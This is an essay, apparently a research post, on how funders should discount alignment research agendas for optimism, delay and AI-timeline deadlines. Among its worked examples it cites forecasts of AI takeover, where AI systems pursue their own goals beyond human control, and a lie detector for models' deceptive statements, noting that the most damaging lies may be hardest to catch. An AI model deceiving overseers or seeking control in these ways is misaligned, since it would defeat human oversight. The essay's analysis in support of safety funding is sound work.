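Exaggeration adds to the effect. In *The environmental planning fallacy*, Pannell reports that plans for environmental projects often overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by a factor of ten or more, and warns that funders may end up supporting the most exaggerated plans. The factor is Pannell's judgement as an experienced economist, and part of it comes from costs that planners left out. Pannell's team corrects for exaggeration before ranking projects, by asking applicants about specific risks and having independent experts review their assumptions.

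### Shrinking an estimate

The remedy for the optimizer's curse is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average of similar projects, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is. If the errors and the true values both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of an agenda's true value is:

(τ²x + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²)

Here x is the funder's estimate of this agenda's value, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in that estimate. The average true value of similar agendas is μ, and τ is the standard deviation of their true values.

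Suppose the next best use of the money is worth 1 and similar agendas are also worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A funder estimates that a new agenda is worth 10, with a standard error of 3. Then μ = 1, τ = 1, x = 10 and σ = 3, and the formula gives (1 × 10 + 9 × 1) / (1 + 9) = 1.9. The agenda therefore looks only about twice as good as the next best use of the money.

The estimate gets a weight of only one tenth here because σ² is nine times τ². Such a low weight seems reasonable, since Open Philanthropy's forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation in whether milestones were met, and the benefit of an alignment agenda is harder to predict than whether a milestone will be met.

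Shrinkage can also change which proposal ranks first. Suppose a second agenda has an estimate of only 4, but a standard error of 1. Its value after shrinkage is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, which is higher than the first agenda's 1.9. The funder should prefer the second agenda, even though it promises less, because it has better evidence.

The funder can estimate σ by asking two reviewers to value the same proposals independently. The differences between their estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.4 times σ, so a standard deviation of around 4.2 implies that σ is 3. This method misses any error that both reviewers share, such as one caused by a common belief that interpretability will work. The funder can then find τ from the spread of past estimates, whose variance should equal τ² + σ². If that variance is 10 and σ² is 9, τ² is 1. The average, μ, has to come from what past agendas delivered,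 so thin records affect this estimate most.

### When a few agendas are worth far more than the rest

The formula assumes that exceptional agendas are extremely rare. With μ = 1 and τ = 1, an agenda truly worth 10 would be nine standard deviations above the average, which practically never happens in a normal distribution. The formula therefore treats an estimate of 10 as almost entirely error.

Research may not be like that. One method that becomes standard can be worth more than hundreds of others combined. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Startups are an example. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the companies that came out of its grants were worth about $50 million in total, and one company accounted for much of that.

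A funder can allow for this by assuming that most agendas come from the same narrow range as before and a few come from a much wider one. In this table, the wider range also has an average of 1, but its standard deviation is 10. The estimate is still 10, with a standard error of 3.

| Share of agendas from the wider range | Value after shrinkage |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 20 | 4.7 |
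| 1 in 5 | 7.4 |

The heavy tail mainly affects extreme estimates. If the estimate were 4 instead of 10, with the same error, the first row would give 1.3 and the third row 1.4. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) applies a related method to experiments at Meta, varying the amount of shrinkage by experiment. The method reduced bias more than existing methods did. Meta runs enough experiments to learn how common large effects are, but alignment funders can't yet learn this about their grants.

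The public records are too small to show which row is right. A set of 23 grants would contain no exceptional agenda about 31% of the time if one agenda in 20 were exceptional, and about 79% of the time if one in 100 were. A funder who saw no exceptional grant among 23 could reasonably believe either rate, and the value after shrinkage would be 4.7 under the first rate and 2.7 under the second.

Advocates of ambitious agendas tend to overlook that errors can have heavy tails too. Suppose one agenda in 20 comes from the wider range, but one estimate in 20 also has a standard error of 10. The value after shrinkage then falls from 4.7 to 3.7. If tenfold exaggeration is as common in alignment proposals as Pannell thinks it is in environmental ones, a very high estimate is more likely to reflect an error than an exceptional agenda. The best response is to look for evidence that would distinguish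 the two, such as a small experiment that should fail if the agenda is ordinary.

### Counting the same optimism twice

Multiplying a shrunk estimate by f corrects for the same shortfall twice, because the average used to shrink it already reflects what similar agendas delivered. In the example, that average pulled the estimate down from 10 to 1.9. Multiplying by an f of 0.5 would lower it again to 0.95, just below the value of the next best use of the money, and the funder would reject the agenda.

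Applicants as a group may overstate their benefits, and the funder also picks proposals whose estimates happen to be too high. Shrinkage corrects the second error but assumes that estimates are right on average. If they aren't, the funder should correct for the general exaggeration before shrinking. Suppose applicants typically promise twice what they deliver. The funder halves the estimate from 10 to 5, and if the standard error of the corrected figure is still 3, shrinkage gives (5 + 9) / 10 = 1.4, which is enough for the agenda to pass.

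This order works only if the funder measured the exaggeration across all applicants, including those it turned down, or judged it from something other than results. Nearly all records cover only funded grants. An f calculated from those grants already includes the disappointment that comes from choosing the best-looking proposals, so a funder who has only that f should either multiply by it or shrink, but not both. Multiplying is simpler and suits a funder with one proposal and a rough reference class. Shrinking is better for comparing proposals whose evidence differs in quality, because multiplying by a single f discounts careful and wild estimates by the same proportion.

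Staff forecasts can cause the same problem. Open Philanthropy's staff and GiveWell's researchers were close to right on average because they had already allowed for some disappointment, so multiplying their estimates by 0.5 would have made the estimates less accurate.

### A range for f

The evidence on how much projects deliver comes from several fields and uses different yardsticks.

| Evidence | Compared with | f |
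|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, events that staff thought likely | Staff forecasts | 0.94–1.0 |
| GiveWell, five grants | GiveWell's estimates | 0.2–1.8, average 0.9 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, with half credit for disappointing grants | The fund's hopes | 0.54–0.74 |
| Rail projects | Promoters' passenger forecasts | About 0.5 |
| Cancer replications | Experiments selected | 0.26 |

The ratios are lowest when projects are measured against what their own promoters said they would do. For an alignment agenda judged against its own proposal, f = 0.5 is a reasonable central estimate, 0.75 is optimistic, and 0.2 is pessimistic. The optimistic value matches the ratio for the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, excluding the obscure ones. The pessimistic value matches the ratio for GiveWell's worst grant and is slightly below the cancer project's.

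This range already includes agendas that stop early, so the funder shouldn't discount again for that risk. If between a third and a half of ambitious agendas stop early and produce results worth a tenth of what they promised, and the rest deliver three quarters, f is between 0.43 and 0.53. That agrees with the central estimate, although the three-quarters figure is an assumption.

The central estimate of one half is an average, and many agendas will instead deliver most of what they promised or almost nothing. None of the records compares a set of alignment proposals with what each one achieved, so the range for f is less certain than the range for k. A funder that starts from its own staff's careful forecast should use an f much closer to 1.

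### Milestones and risk

All of these figures measure results such as a paper, a tool or a number of people reached. An alignment grant is meant to reduce the risk from AI, and a team can meet every milestone without reducing it. Some of Open Philanthropy's predictions, for example, were only about whether a grantee would hire analysts, or whether staff would want to renew the grant.

Astral Codex Ten paid for a survey on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The team published a paper reporting broad public support. The blog's author expected the paper to make such trials more likely but found the effect hard to measure, even knowing exactly what the grant had produced. In a review of both grant rounds, the author wrote that earlier worries about projects reaching a "cool intermediate accomplishment and then stagnating" had almost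 always been correct.

Even a measurable improvement may have causes other than the grant. GiveWell's pneumonia grant paid for advice to Tanzania's government, and the share of health facilities stocking the antibiotic amoxicillin rose from about 50% to 90%. GiveWell found that medicines the grant hadn't targeted had also become more available, though more slowly, so the grant probably caused only part of the increase. An alignment funder could likewise check whether AI companies' other safety methods improved just as fast without the funder's help.

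The lie detector's drop from catching eight lies in ten to catching four gives it an f of 0.5. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a company adopts the tool, and a one-in-two chance that the company would otherwise have had nothing similar. If the proposal treated both as certain, the expected reduction in risk is about 8% of what it promised (0.5 × 1/3 × 1/2). Even 8% is right only if the lies the tool catches are as dangerous as the ones it misses, and a model's most damaging lies may also be the hardest to detect.

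The funder should therefore record whether its f applies to the result or to the reduction in risk. The difference matters less when the funder is comparing two alignment agendas that face similar obstacles to adoption, because the same discount applies to both and cancels out. It matters a lot when the next best use of the money has a more direct effect, such as paying for security staff who would start protecting a company's models within months.

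## Calculating whether a late and reduced result is still worth funding

A funder with a range for the delay multiplier, k, and for the payoff fraction, f, can calculate what an agenda is worth after both discounts. Suppose a team promises a benefit B after t years. The result comes into use after kt + a years, where a is the adoption lag, and helps only if the deadline, D, is still ahead. The expected value is therefore:

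value = f × B × P(D > kt + a)

The last term is the probability that the deadline falls later than kt + a years from now. The formula treats the benefit as a threshold payoff, so an agenda that misses the deadline is worth nothing.

The simplest assumption is that the deadline, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving in every year. D then follows an exponential distribution, and P(D > x) = exp(−x/M), where M is the average time until the deadline. If M is six years, the deadline has about a 15% chance of arriving in any one year. The chance that it has still not arrived is 61% after three years, 37% after six and 22% after nine.

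If everything went as promised, the agenda would be worth B × exp(−(t + a)/M). Dividing the delivered value by this gives the share of the promised value that survives:

share kept = f × exp(−(k − 1)t/M)

The adoption lag cancels out because the promised result would have faced the same lag. The calculation then depends only on f and on the delay in years, (k − 1)t, relative to M.

This table uses M = 6:

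| k | f | A three-year promise keeps | A one-year promise keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 58% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 11% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 7% | 14% |

The third row combines the pessimistic delay with an f between the central and pessimistic estimates, so it is harsh but not the worst case. A result promised in three years arrives six years late and keeps 0.3 × exp(−1), or 11%, of its promised value. A result promised in one year arrives two years late and keeps 21%.

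Delay also costs money. If the funder pays the team throughout, the cost rises by a factor of k, and the benefit per dollar falls by the same factor. In the third row, the three-year project then delivers 3.7% of its promised benefit per dollar, and the one-year project delivers 7.2%. These figures are slightly too low, because the funder would stop paying if the deadline passed while the team was still working. With that included, the funder can expect to pay the three-year team for 4.7 years instead of 2.4, so the cost only doubles.

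The formula gives the value of the result, which may be more than the value of the grant. In an essay on research of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt points out that if one funder declines to pay for research, somebody else usually does the research later. If another funder would have backed the same agenda two years from now, the grant only brings the result forward by two years. With M = 6, that is worth 1 − exp(−2/6), or 28% of the result's value, and only that part should be credited to the grant.

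### How delay can reverse a ranking

Consider two agendas that cost the same. The long agenda promises 10 units of benefit in three years, and the short agenda promises 5 units in one year. With M = 6 and no adoption lag, their values are:

| Assumption | Long agenda | Short agenda |
|---|---|---|
| As promised | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| k = 2, f = 0.5 | 1.84 | 1.79 |
| k = 3, f = 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The long agenda is well ahead if both agendas deliver as promised, almost level in the central case, and behind in the harsh case. The payoff fraction reduces the value of both agendas by the same proportion, so only the delay changes their ranking. Tripling both schedules adds six years to the long agenda and two years to the short one.

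The ranking changes at k = M × ln(ratio of promised benefits) / (difference in promised times), which here is 6 × ln(2) / 2, or about 2.1. A funder who is confident that k is below 2 should choose the long agenda, and one who is confident that it is well above 2 should choose the short one. Records from other fields put the central estimate of k very close to 2.1, so the funder would learn more from the two teams' histories of meeting deadlines than from refining the estimates of benefit.

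The same equation gives the value of M, the average time to the deadline, above which the long agenda leads. That value is 2.9 years if both teams finish on schedule (k = 1), 5.8 years at k = 2, and 8.7 years at k = 3.

### The break-even line

A funder who has only one proposal needs to compare it with the next best use of the money. Suppose the agenda, if it went as promised, would be worth five times as much as that alternative, and that the funder has already discounted the alternative for its own delays and shortfalls. The agenda breaks even when it keeps exactly one fifth of its promised value. For each k, this fixes the smallest f that is good enough, and the resulting pairs form the break-even line:

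| k | Three-year promise, fixed cost | One-year promise, fixed cost | Three-year promise, team paid throughout | One-year promise, team paid throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.28 | Over 1 | 0.84 |

An entry above 1 means the agenda would have to deliver more than it promised to justify the delay. At a fixed cost, both agendas pass the central test of k = 2 and f = 0.5. If the funder pays for the extra years, the three-year agenda fails that test and the one-year agenda barely passes. Whether an agenda is still worth funding can therefore depend on who pays for an overrun, so a funder should settle that before arguing about f.

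The Green Book, HM Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, uses a similar idea called a "switching value", which is the value an uncertain input would need to take for officials to change their recommendation. If the funder of the three-year agenda expects k = 2 and a fixed cost, the switching value for f is 0.33. If the funder instead expects f = 0.5, the switching value for k is 2.8. The break-even line joins all such pairs, which is useful because k and f are both uncertain and an agenda can fail when both turn out moderately worse than expected.

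Reviewers can use the line without agreeing on exact numbers. If one expects k = 1.5 and f = 0.4 and another expects k = 2 and f = 0.6, both points lie on the same side of the line for the three-year agenda at a fixed cost, so they can approve it.

To still be worth funding at k = 3 and f = 0.3, a three-year agenda with a fixed cost must look about nine times as good as the alternative, and a one-year agenda about five times. If the funder pays throughout, those figures rise to 27 and 14. A funder should shrink an estimate that high before relying on it.

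### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Multiplying a promised time by k makes sense if the promise contains some information. But for a problem such as finding a mathematical guarantee of safe behaviour, the team may not know whether the work needs one year or fifty. When difficulty is this uncertain, Cotton-Barratt (2015) suggests in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that the chance of success should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from one year of work to two then adds as much chance of success as going from ten years to twenty.

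If the team works at a steady pace and the time to a solution follows a log-uniform distribution between x and y years, the chance of finishing within z years is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x). For both the long and short agendas, the funder can choose a range with the promised time in the middle on a log scale. For the three-year promise, a hundredfold range runs from about four months to 30 years, and a tenfold range from about one year to nine and a half. The delay multiplier multiplies both ends of the range.

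| Uncertainty about the time needed | Long agenda as promised | Short agenda as promised | Long agenda, k = 3, f = 0.3 | Short agenda, k = 3, f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 4.2 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Tenfold range | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Hundredfold range | 5.4 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

With a hundredfold range, the reversal disappears, and the long agenda keeps its lead until k reaches about 5.9. When the time is fixed, tripling it means the long agenda takes nine years, and the deadline has usually passed by then. But when the time is very uncertain, the agenda still has a 41% chance of finishing within six years after tripling, because the problem may turn out to be easy, and nearly all of the agenda's value comes from that possibility.

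This helps ambitious agendas, so a funder should check whether it is realistic. With k = 3 and a hundredfold range, the long agenda has a 26% chance of finishing within the promised three years, which is close to the 30% of thesis students who met their own best estimate. But it also has an 11% chance of finishing in half the promised time, whereas all ten weapon systems that Marshall and Meckling studied were late. A team that can write a detailed schedule probably knows enough to rule out a very quick success, so the tenfold row, where the short agenda still leads, suits it better. The hundredfold row suits a team that can't say what the main steps are.

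The top of the range affects the result much less than the bottom. If the slowest case for the delayed long agenda were 900 years instead of 90, the agenda's value would fall by a third. Cotton-Barratt argues more generally that even a poor guess about how much more work a problem might need seldom changes the answer by more than a factor of ten or so, because the guess enters the calculation through a logarithm.

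A log-uniform model also implies that the longer a team has worked without success, the less likely it is to succeed in the next year, so a funder should not assume that a late team is close to finishing. Under the hundredfold range with k = 3, a team that has worked for three years without success has about an 8% chance of succeeding in the next year. After nine years, the chance is below 5%, because that long without success mostly rules out the possibility that the problem is easy.

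A range that extends to 90 years already includes agendas that in practice never finish, so in this model the funder should estimate f from finished projects only. That might put f nearer 0.75 than 0.5, which would raise the value of both agendas without changing their order.

### What the 2026 evidence implies about the deadline

The choice of M affects these results more than any other estimate the funder makes, and forecasts made in 2026 imply averages from about one year to 17. Much of the recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended its work on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that AI can complete about half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's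 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so extending the time horizon from a week to a year takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at the current rate. Reaching a working decade would take about a year longer. Measurement errors change these dates little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at this pace.

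But the trend can't supply a value for D, because nobody knows how long a task an AI system must be able to complete before it counts as decisive. The horizon also mostly covers tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If decisive systems need that kind of judgement, the deadline may be further away than the trend suggests.

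A separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), bears more directly on the pace of AI development. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. A funder who set M at six years assuming the old pace would have to cut it to three, or to between 2 and 4.6 across METR's range. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

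Some forecasters moved their dates because of the study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect the arrival in 2027 of AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

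In November, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, similarly warned an audience in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). In such a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals and no person could stop them. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) gives his estimate as close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. In an interview published by Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow.

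The deadline passes if there is a takeover, but it also passes if a company builds a decisive system with imperfect methods and nothing terrible happens. The chance that the deadline has passed is therefore at least the chance of a takeover, so Christiano's 50% estimate implies an M of at most 4.3 years.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median date of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world, which Wiblin describes as the deadline for alignment. Ord could not rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

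This table converts each forecast into the M that would produce it and applies k = 3 and f = 0.3:

| Forecast | Implied M (years) | A three-year promise keeps | A one-year promise keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% chance of fully capable AI before 2028 | 1.1–2.6 | 0.1–3% | 5–14% |
| Christiano: one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | 2.5 | 3% | 13% |
| Christiano: 50% chance of takeover within three years | At most 4.3 | At most 7% | At most 19% |
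| The value used above | 6 | 11% | 21% |
| Ord: median of 2038 | 17 | 21% | 27% |

Setting M to six years puts the median deadline in early 2031. This is a compromise, and most of the forecasts from November 2026 are shorter. A funder who accepts those forecasts should use three years or less. At M = 3, after the harsh discounts, the long agenda is worth 0.15 and the short one is worth 0.55, so the choice between them is no longer close.

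A compromise value of M hides the disagreement, though. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that people should plan for a wide spread of dates, since even forecasters who expect AI soon think there is a real chance it arrives much later. In the model, this means averaging the probabilities of success under different deadlines. If the funder gives equal weight to an M of 2.5, 6 and 17 years, with k = 3 and f = 0.3, the short agenda leads by only 0.87 to 0.84, and about 70% of the long agenda's value comes from the case where M is 17. Backing the long agenda is then mostly a bet that Ord is right, which a funder may reasonably want in a portfolio.

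### What a slowdown would change

Several people who expect an early deadline also want to postpone it. According to Patel, Christiano argues that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

If developers halved the pace of progress, M would double. If M rose from three years to six, for example, the chance that a result due in six years would arrive in time would rise from 14% to 37%. A complete two-year pause starting now would instead multiply the chance of success for every result due after the pause by exp(2/M), which is about 1.9 when M is three. That would make late results more valuable but wouldn't change their ranking, since all of them would gain by the same factor.

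The funder shouldn't count on either. Given a 30% chance of the slower pace and a 70% chance of no change, the result due in six years has about a 20% chance of arriving in time. A pause might also delay some alignment research, because teams that study the newest models would have fewer to study.

### If AI progress also runs late

AI developers' projects could also overrun. Suppose the deadline arrives m times as late as forecast. The share of promised value that remains is then f × exp(−(k/m − 1)t/M), so the effect of delay depends on k/m, which is how late the research is relative to AI. If both take three times as long as expected, the delays cancel. The long agenda is then worth 1.8 and the short one 1.3, so their ranking no longer reverses.

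*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the best recent case that AI is behind schedule. It compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the internal horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about a year and a half behind. That would lengthen a 20-month forecast to about 38 months and roughly cancel a research delay of k = 2. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the benchmarks predict, so the lag could be longer.

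Recent forecasts have erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI capabilities. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on its software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, it had risen from about five hours to about 12, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The most aggressive version of the model Lifland and colleagues used in August gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they later inferred from METR's study.

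These forecasters were mostly predicting other people's work, and Buehler and colleagues found that observers tend to expect projects to take longer than they do, so a funder has no good reason to assume that AI forecasts are optimistic in the way grant proposals are. Naam's evidence is about how useful AI is at work today, and the other evidence is about how fast it is improving. Both could be right, but the rate of improvement matters more for a deadline several years away. Setting m = 1 seems fair, with 0.5 and 2 as alternatives. At k = 2, the long agenda keeps 22% or 100% of its value under those alternatives, before the funder applies f.

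Delays in the two fields may also share causes. A shortage of computing power would slow both AI development and the experiments of alignment researchers, and faster AI would help both. It might seem that such a link protects slow agendas, since the deadline would recede whenever the research ran late. In fact, it mostly protects fast ones. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and M is equally likely to be 3 or 9. This table compares the chance of finishing in time when the two are unrelated with the chance when slow research always accompanies slow AI:

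| Promised time | Unrelated delays | Linked delays |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 67% | 72% |
| Three years | 38% | 37% |
| Six years | 20% | 14% |

A six-year agenda depends on research going quickly while AI goes slowly. A one-year agenda is in danger only if research goes slowly while AI goes quickly. If delays to research and AI are linked, neither combination can occur, which hurts the six-year agenda and helps the one-year agenda. A funder who expects linked delays should therefore be somewhat more wary of long agendas, even after allowing for a later deadline.

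### Whether early or late deadlines deserve more weight

In the model, a success has the same benefit whenever the deadline falls. People who expect AI soon often argue that early deadlines deserve extra weight, because the risk is greater and fewer people will have had time to work on it. Cotton-Barratt set out a version of this argument in 2015. If the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total work done, an extra year of work raises that chance more when the deadline is early, because other people will have done less.

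Cotton-Barratt compared the value of work on AI arriving within 20 years with that of work on AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplied together, these make work on early arrival about three times as valuable. But Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work today attracts more work later, and there work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable. The individual estimates varied so much that choosing a different person's numbers could have changed either answer. Also, "early" in 2015 meant before 2035, a period that now covers most of the forecasts above.

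Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds a consideration that both of those models leave out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, which may depend on when advanced AI arrives. The note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. An early date leaves institutions little time to prepare, so a small group is more likely to seize control. A very late date makes it more likely that authoritarian governments will lead. Two researchers each guessed the probabilities and multiplied them. Both found that avoiding takeover was worth most in the 2035 world, by about 30–50% over 2027 and by about 60–90% over 2045.

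They also admitted that the same guesses made on another day could have reversed the order of the first two. The argument also gives a more durable rule, which is that a person should focus on the 2027 case only if they can reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more there than in the 2035 case, before allowing for how likely each case is. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet that condition. Funders are less likely to, because money is hard to spend well at short notice, and a longer wait gives them time to build organisations and perhaps to pay for AI researchers.

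Valuing success more in worlds with later deadlines narrows the gap between the long agenda and the short one but doesn't close it. With k = 3, the long agenda's result arrives after nine years, so it helps only if the deadline falls in late 2035 or later. For the long agenda to overtake the short one with M = 6 and f = 0.3, success in those worlds would have to be worth at least 72% more than in worlds with an earlier deadline. Forethought's estimates are lower than that, and they fall again for 2045.

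Forethought's argument is stronger as a reason to save money. Waiting a year multiplies the chance that the deadline is still ahead by exp(−1/M), so the money has to grow enough to compensate, assuming that a dollar buys equally good research in any year. The required growth is 18% a year at M = 6, 40% at M = 3 and only 6% at Ord's median. Forethought says that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, so at M = 6 either saving or spending now could be better. A funder who expects the deadline within a few years therefore has little reason to hold money back, while one who agrees with Ord should count saving among the alternatives that an agenda has to beat.

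## What unfinished research is worth, and whether AI can finish it in time

The deadline formula gives no credit to an agenda that is unfinished at the deadline. That is correct for some agendas, but others will already have produced something useful by then. AI might also complete part of the work much faster than the people who planned it. Both points favour long agendas, whose advocates can easily overstate them.

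### Threshold and incremental payoffs

A threshold payoff arrives only when the team finishes. A proof that a training method is safe has a threshold payoff, because a proof with a missing step proves nothing. An incremental payoff grows with each partial result. If a team is writing tests for 20 dangerous behaviours, developers can use the first six while the team works on the rest.

Suppose both agendas promise 10 units of benefit in three years but actually need nine years (k = 3), and the deadline arrives after 2.7 years, when each is 30% complete. The unfinished proof is worth nothing, while the tests are worth 3 units. The teams may not realise how much work remains, since 2.7 years is 90% of the schedule they promised.

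Averaged over possible deadlines, a threshold agenda that needs T years keeps exp(−T/M) of its value, as in the deadline formula. An agenda whose benefit grows steadily keeps (M/T) × (1 − exp(−T/M)). This table ignores the adoption lag:

| Years needed | Threshold, M = 6 | Incremental, M = 6 | Threshold, M = 3 | Incremental, M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 79% | 37% | 63% |
| 6 | 37% | 63% | 14% | 43% |
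| 9 | 22% | 52% | 5% | 32% |

Whether the long agenda (10 units in three years) beats the short one (5 units in one year) can depend on the shape of the payoff. With k = 3, f = 0.3 and M = 6, the long agenda trails 0.67 to 0.91 when both have threshold payoffs, but leads 1.55 to 1.18 when both payoffs grow steadily. With steady growth and M = 3, the two are level at 0.95.

Applicants therefore have a reason to describe their work as incremental. A funder can check this claim by asking what an outsider could use if the work stopped at 30%. Every agenda has a threshold payoff at first, because it delivers nothing until its first useful result. The benefit may also grow slowly early on, because teams often do the easy parts first. If the benefit grows with the square of the share completed, an agenda that stops at 30% has delivered 9% of its value.

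Many agendas, such as Safeguarded AI with its three original parts, mix the two. A funder can value each portion of such an agenda separately. The range for f already includes some credit for partial results from projects that stopped early, so the funder should add this credit only for work that the deadline cuts short.

### What an unfinished agenda leaves behind

Even an unfinished threshold agenda may leave behind tools, negative results, trained people and better statements of the problem. To value these, the funder should ask who will use each one and what that person would have done without it.

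A tool is worth the time it saves its users, minus the time a free alternative would have saved them. A negative result is worth something if it stops another team from wasting money on the same approach, but only when the test was likely to detect a working method. Suppose an approach has a 20% chance of working. If a test that would detect a working method 80% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to about 5%. If the test would detect one only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 15%, and another team could reasonably try again.

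Unfinished research deserves credit for training people to the extent that they would not have learned the same skills elsewhere. Resolution deserves little credit for this because it doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers available to start other organisations.

A better problem statement matters if somebody works on it. Resolution points out that research on heuristic arguments, which are informal estimates of how a model will behave, has produced conjectures that specialists in other parts of complexity theory might be able to settle. The funder can check whether any of these specialists have started working on them.

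In this invented example, a team has spent $2 million when its agenda stops:

| What remains | Wishful value | Reason for the discount | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that saves two outside groups $100,000 each | $200,000 | 50% chance that they would have found a free alternative | $100,000 |
| Evidence that a $1 million approach fails | $1 million | 20% chance that another team would have tried it, and 60% chance that the team believes the evidence | $120,000 |
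| Three trained researchers, each producing an extra $100,000 of work a year for two years | $600,000 | 70% chance that each would have found similar training | $180,000 |
| A problem statement that saves a later team $150,000 | $150,000 | One-in-three chance that anyone uses it | $50,000 |
| Total | $1.95 million | | $450,000 |

The wishful column shows almost all the money recovered, an estimate that would make any failed project look harmless. The discounted column shows 23% recovered. Both sums measure savings to other researchers, not reductions in risk. The next best use of the money would also train people and produce tools, so the funder must credit it for those too.

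### Leaving the rest to AI

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that incomplete agendas can also help people direct AI research. AI able to do alignment research may appear before people could finish a long agenda. People will then have to choose what the AI works on, and they can direct it only towards ideas they understand well enough to describe. Without partly developed agendas, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. Nesov concludes that even if little time remains, people should still prioritise some work that would take them decades to make practical, such as decision theory and the theory of agents.

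OpenAI's Superalignment team provides the best example so far. Its weak-to-strong experiments measured how much of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one a training method closes. In 2026, other researchers had AI agents try to improve the score on that measure, and the agents beat human researchers, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). But Superalignment left a working experiment and a score to improve, whereas many theoretical agendas would leave neither.

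The argument also depends on there being a period when AI is good enough to do the research, people can still trust it, and the deadline hasn't passed. If AI worked ten times as fast as people for six months, it could do five years' worth of human research. At that speed, it could also repeat three years of human work in less than four months, which makes a head start less valuable. Human work today is therefore mainly valuable if it points the AI towards something it would otherwise have missed or misjudged.

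Somebody must also run the AI on the agenda. Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about who that would be. One thought the leaders of AI companies would decide, so researchers should focus on earning their respect. Another replied that companies sell access to nearly their best models, so anyone can use them for any agenda. A third expected companies to keep more of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it. According to Resolution's announcement, the most capable models are starting to stay unavailable to most people for significant periods, which gives some support to the pessimists. A three-month delay in access would matter more if progress sped up.

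It is also unclear how much earlier human work helps AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. GPT-6 Astra scored highest. It had apparently memorised the published method and partly rebuilt it. Claude Fable 5.1 also knew the method, but tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the human result. The published method probably helped Astra, but it was complete, and an unfinished agenda would give a model less to work from.

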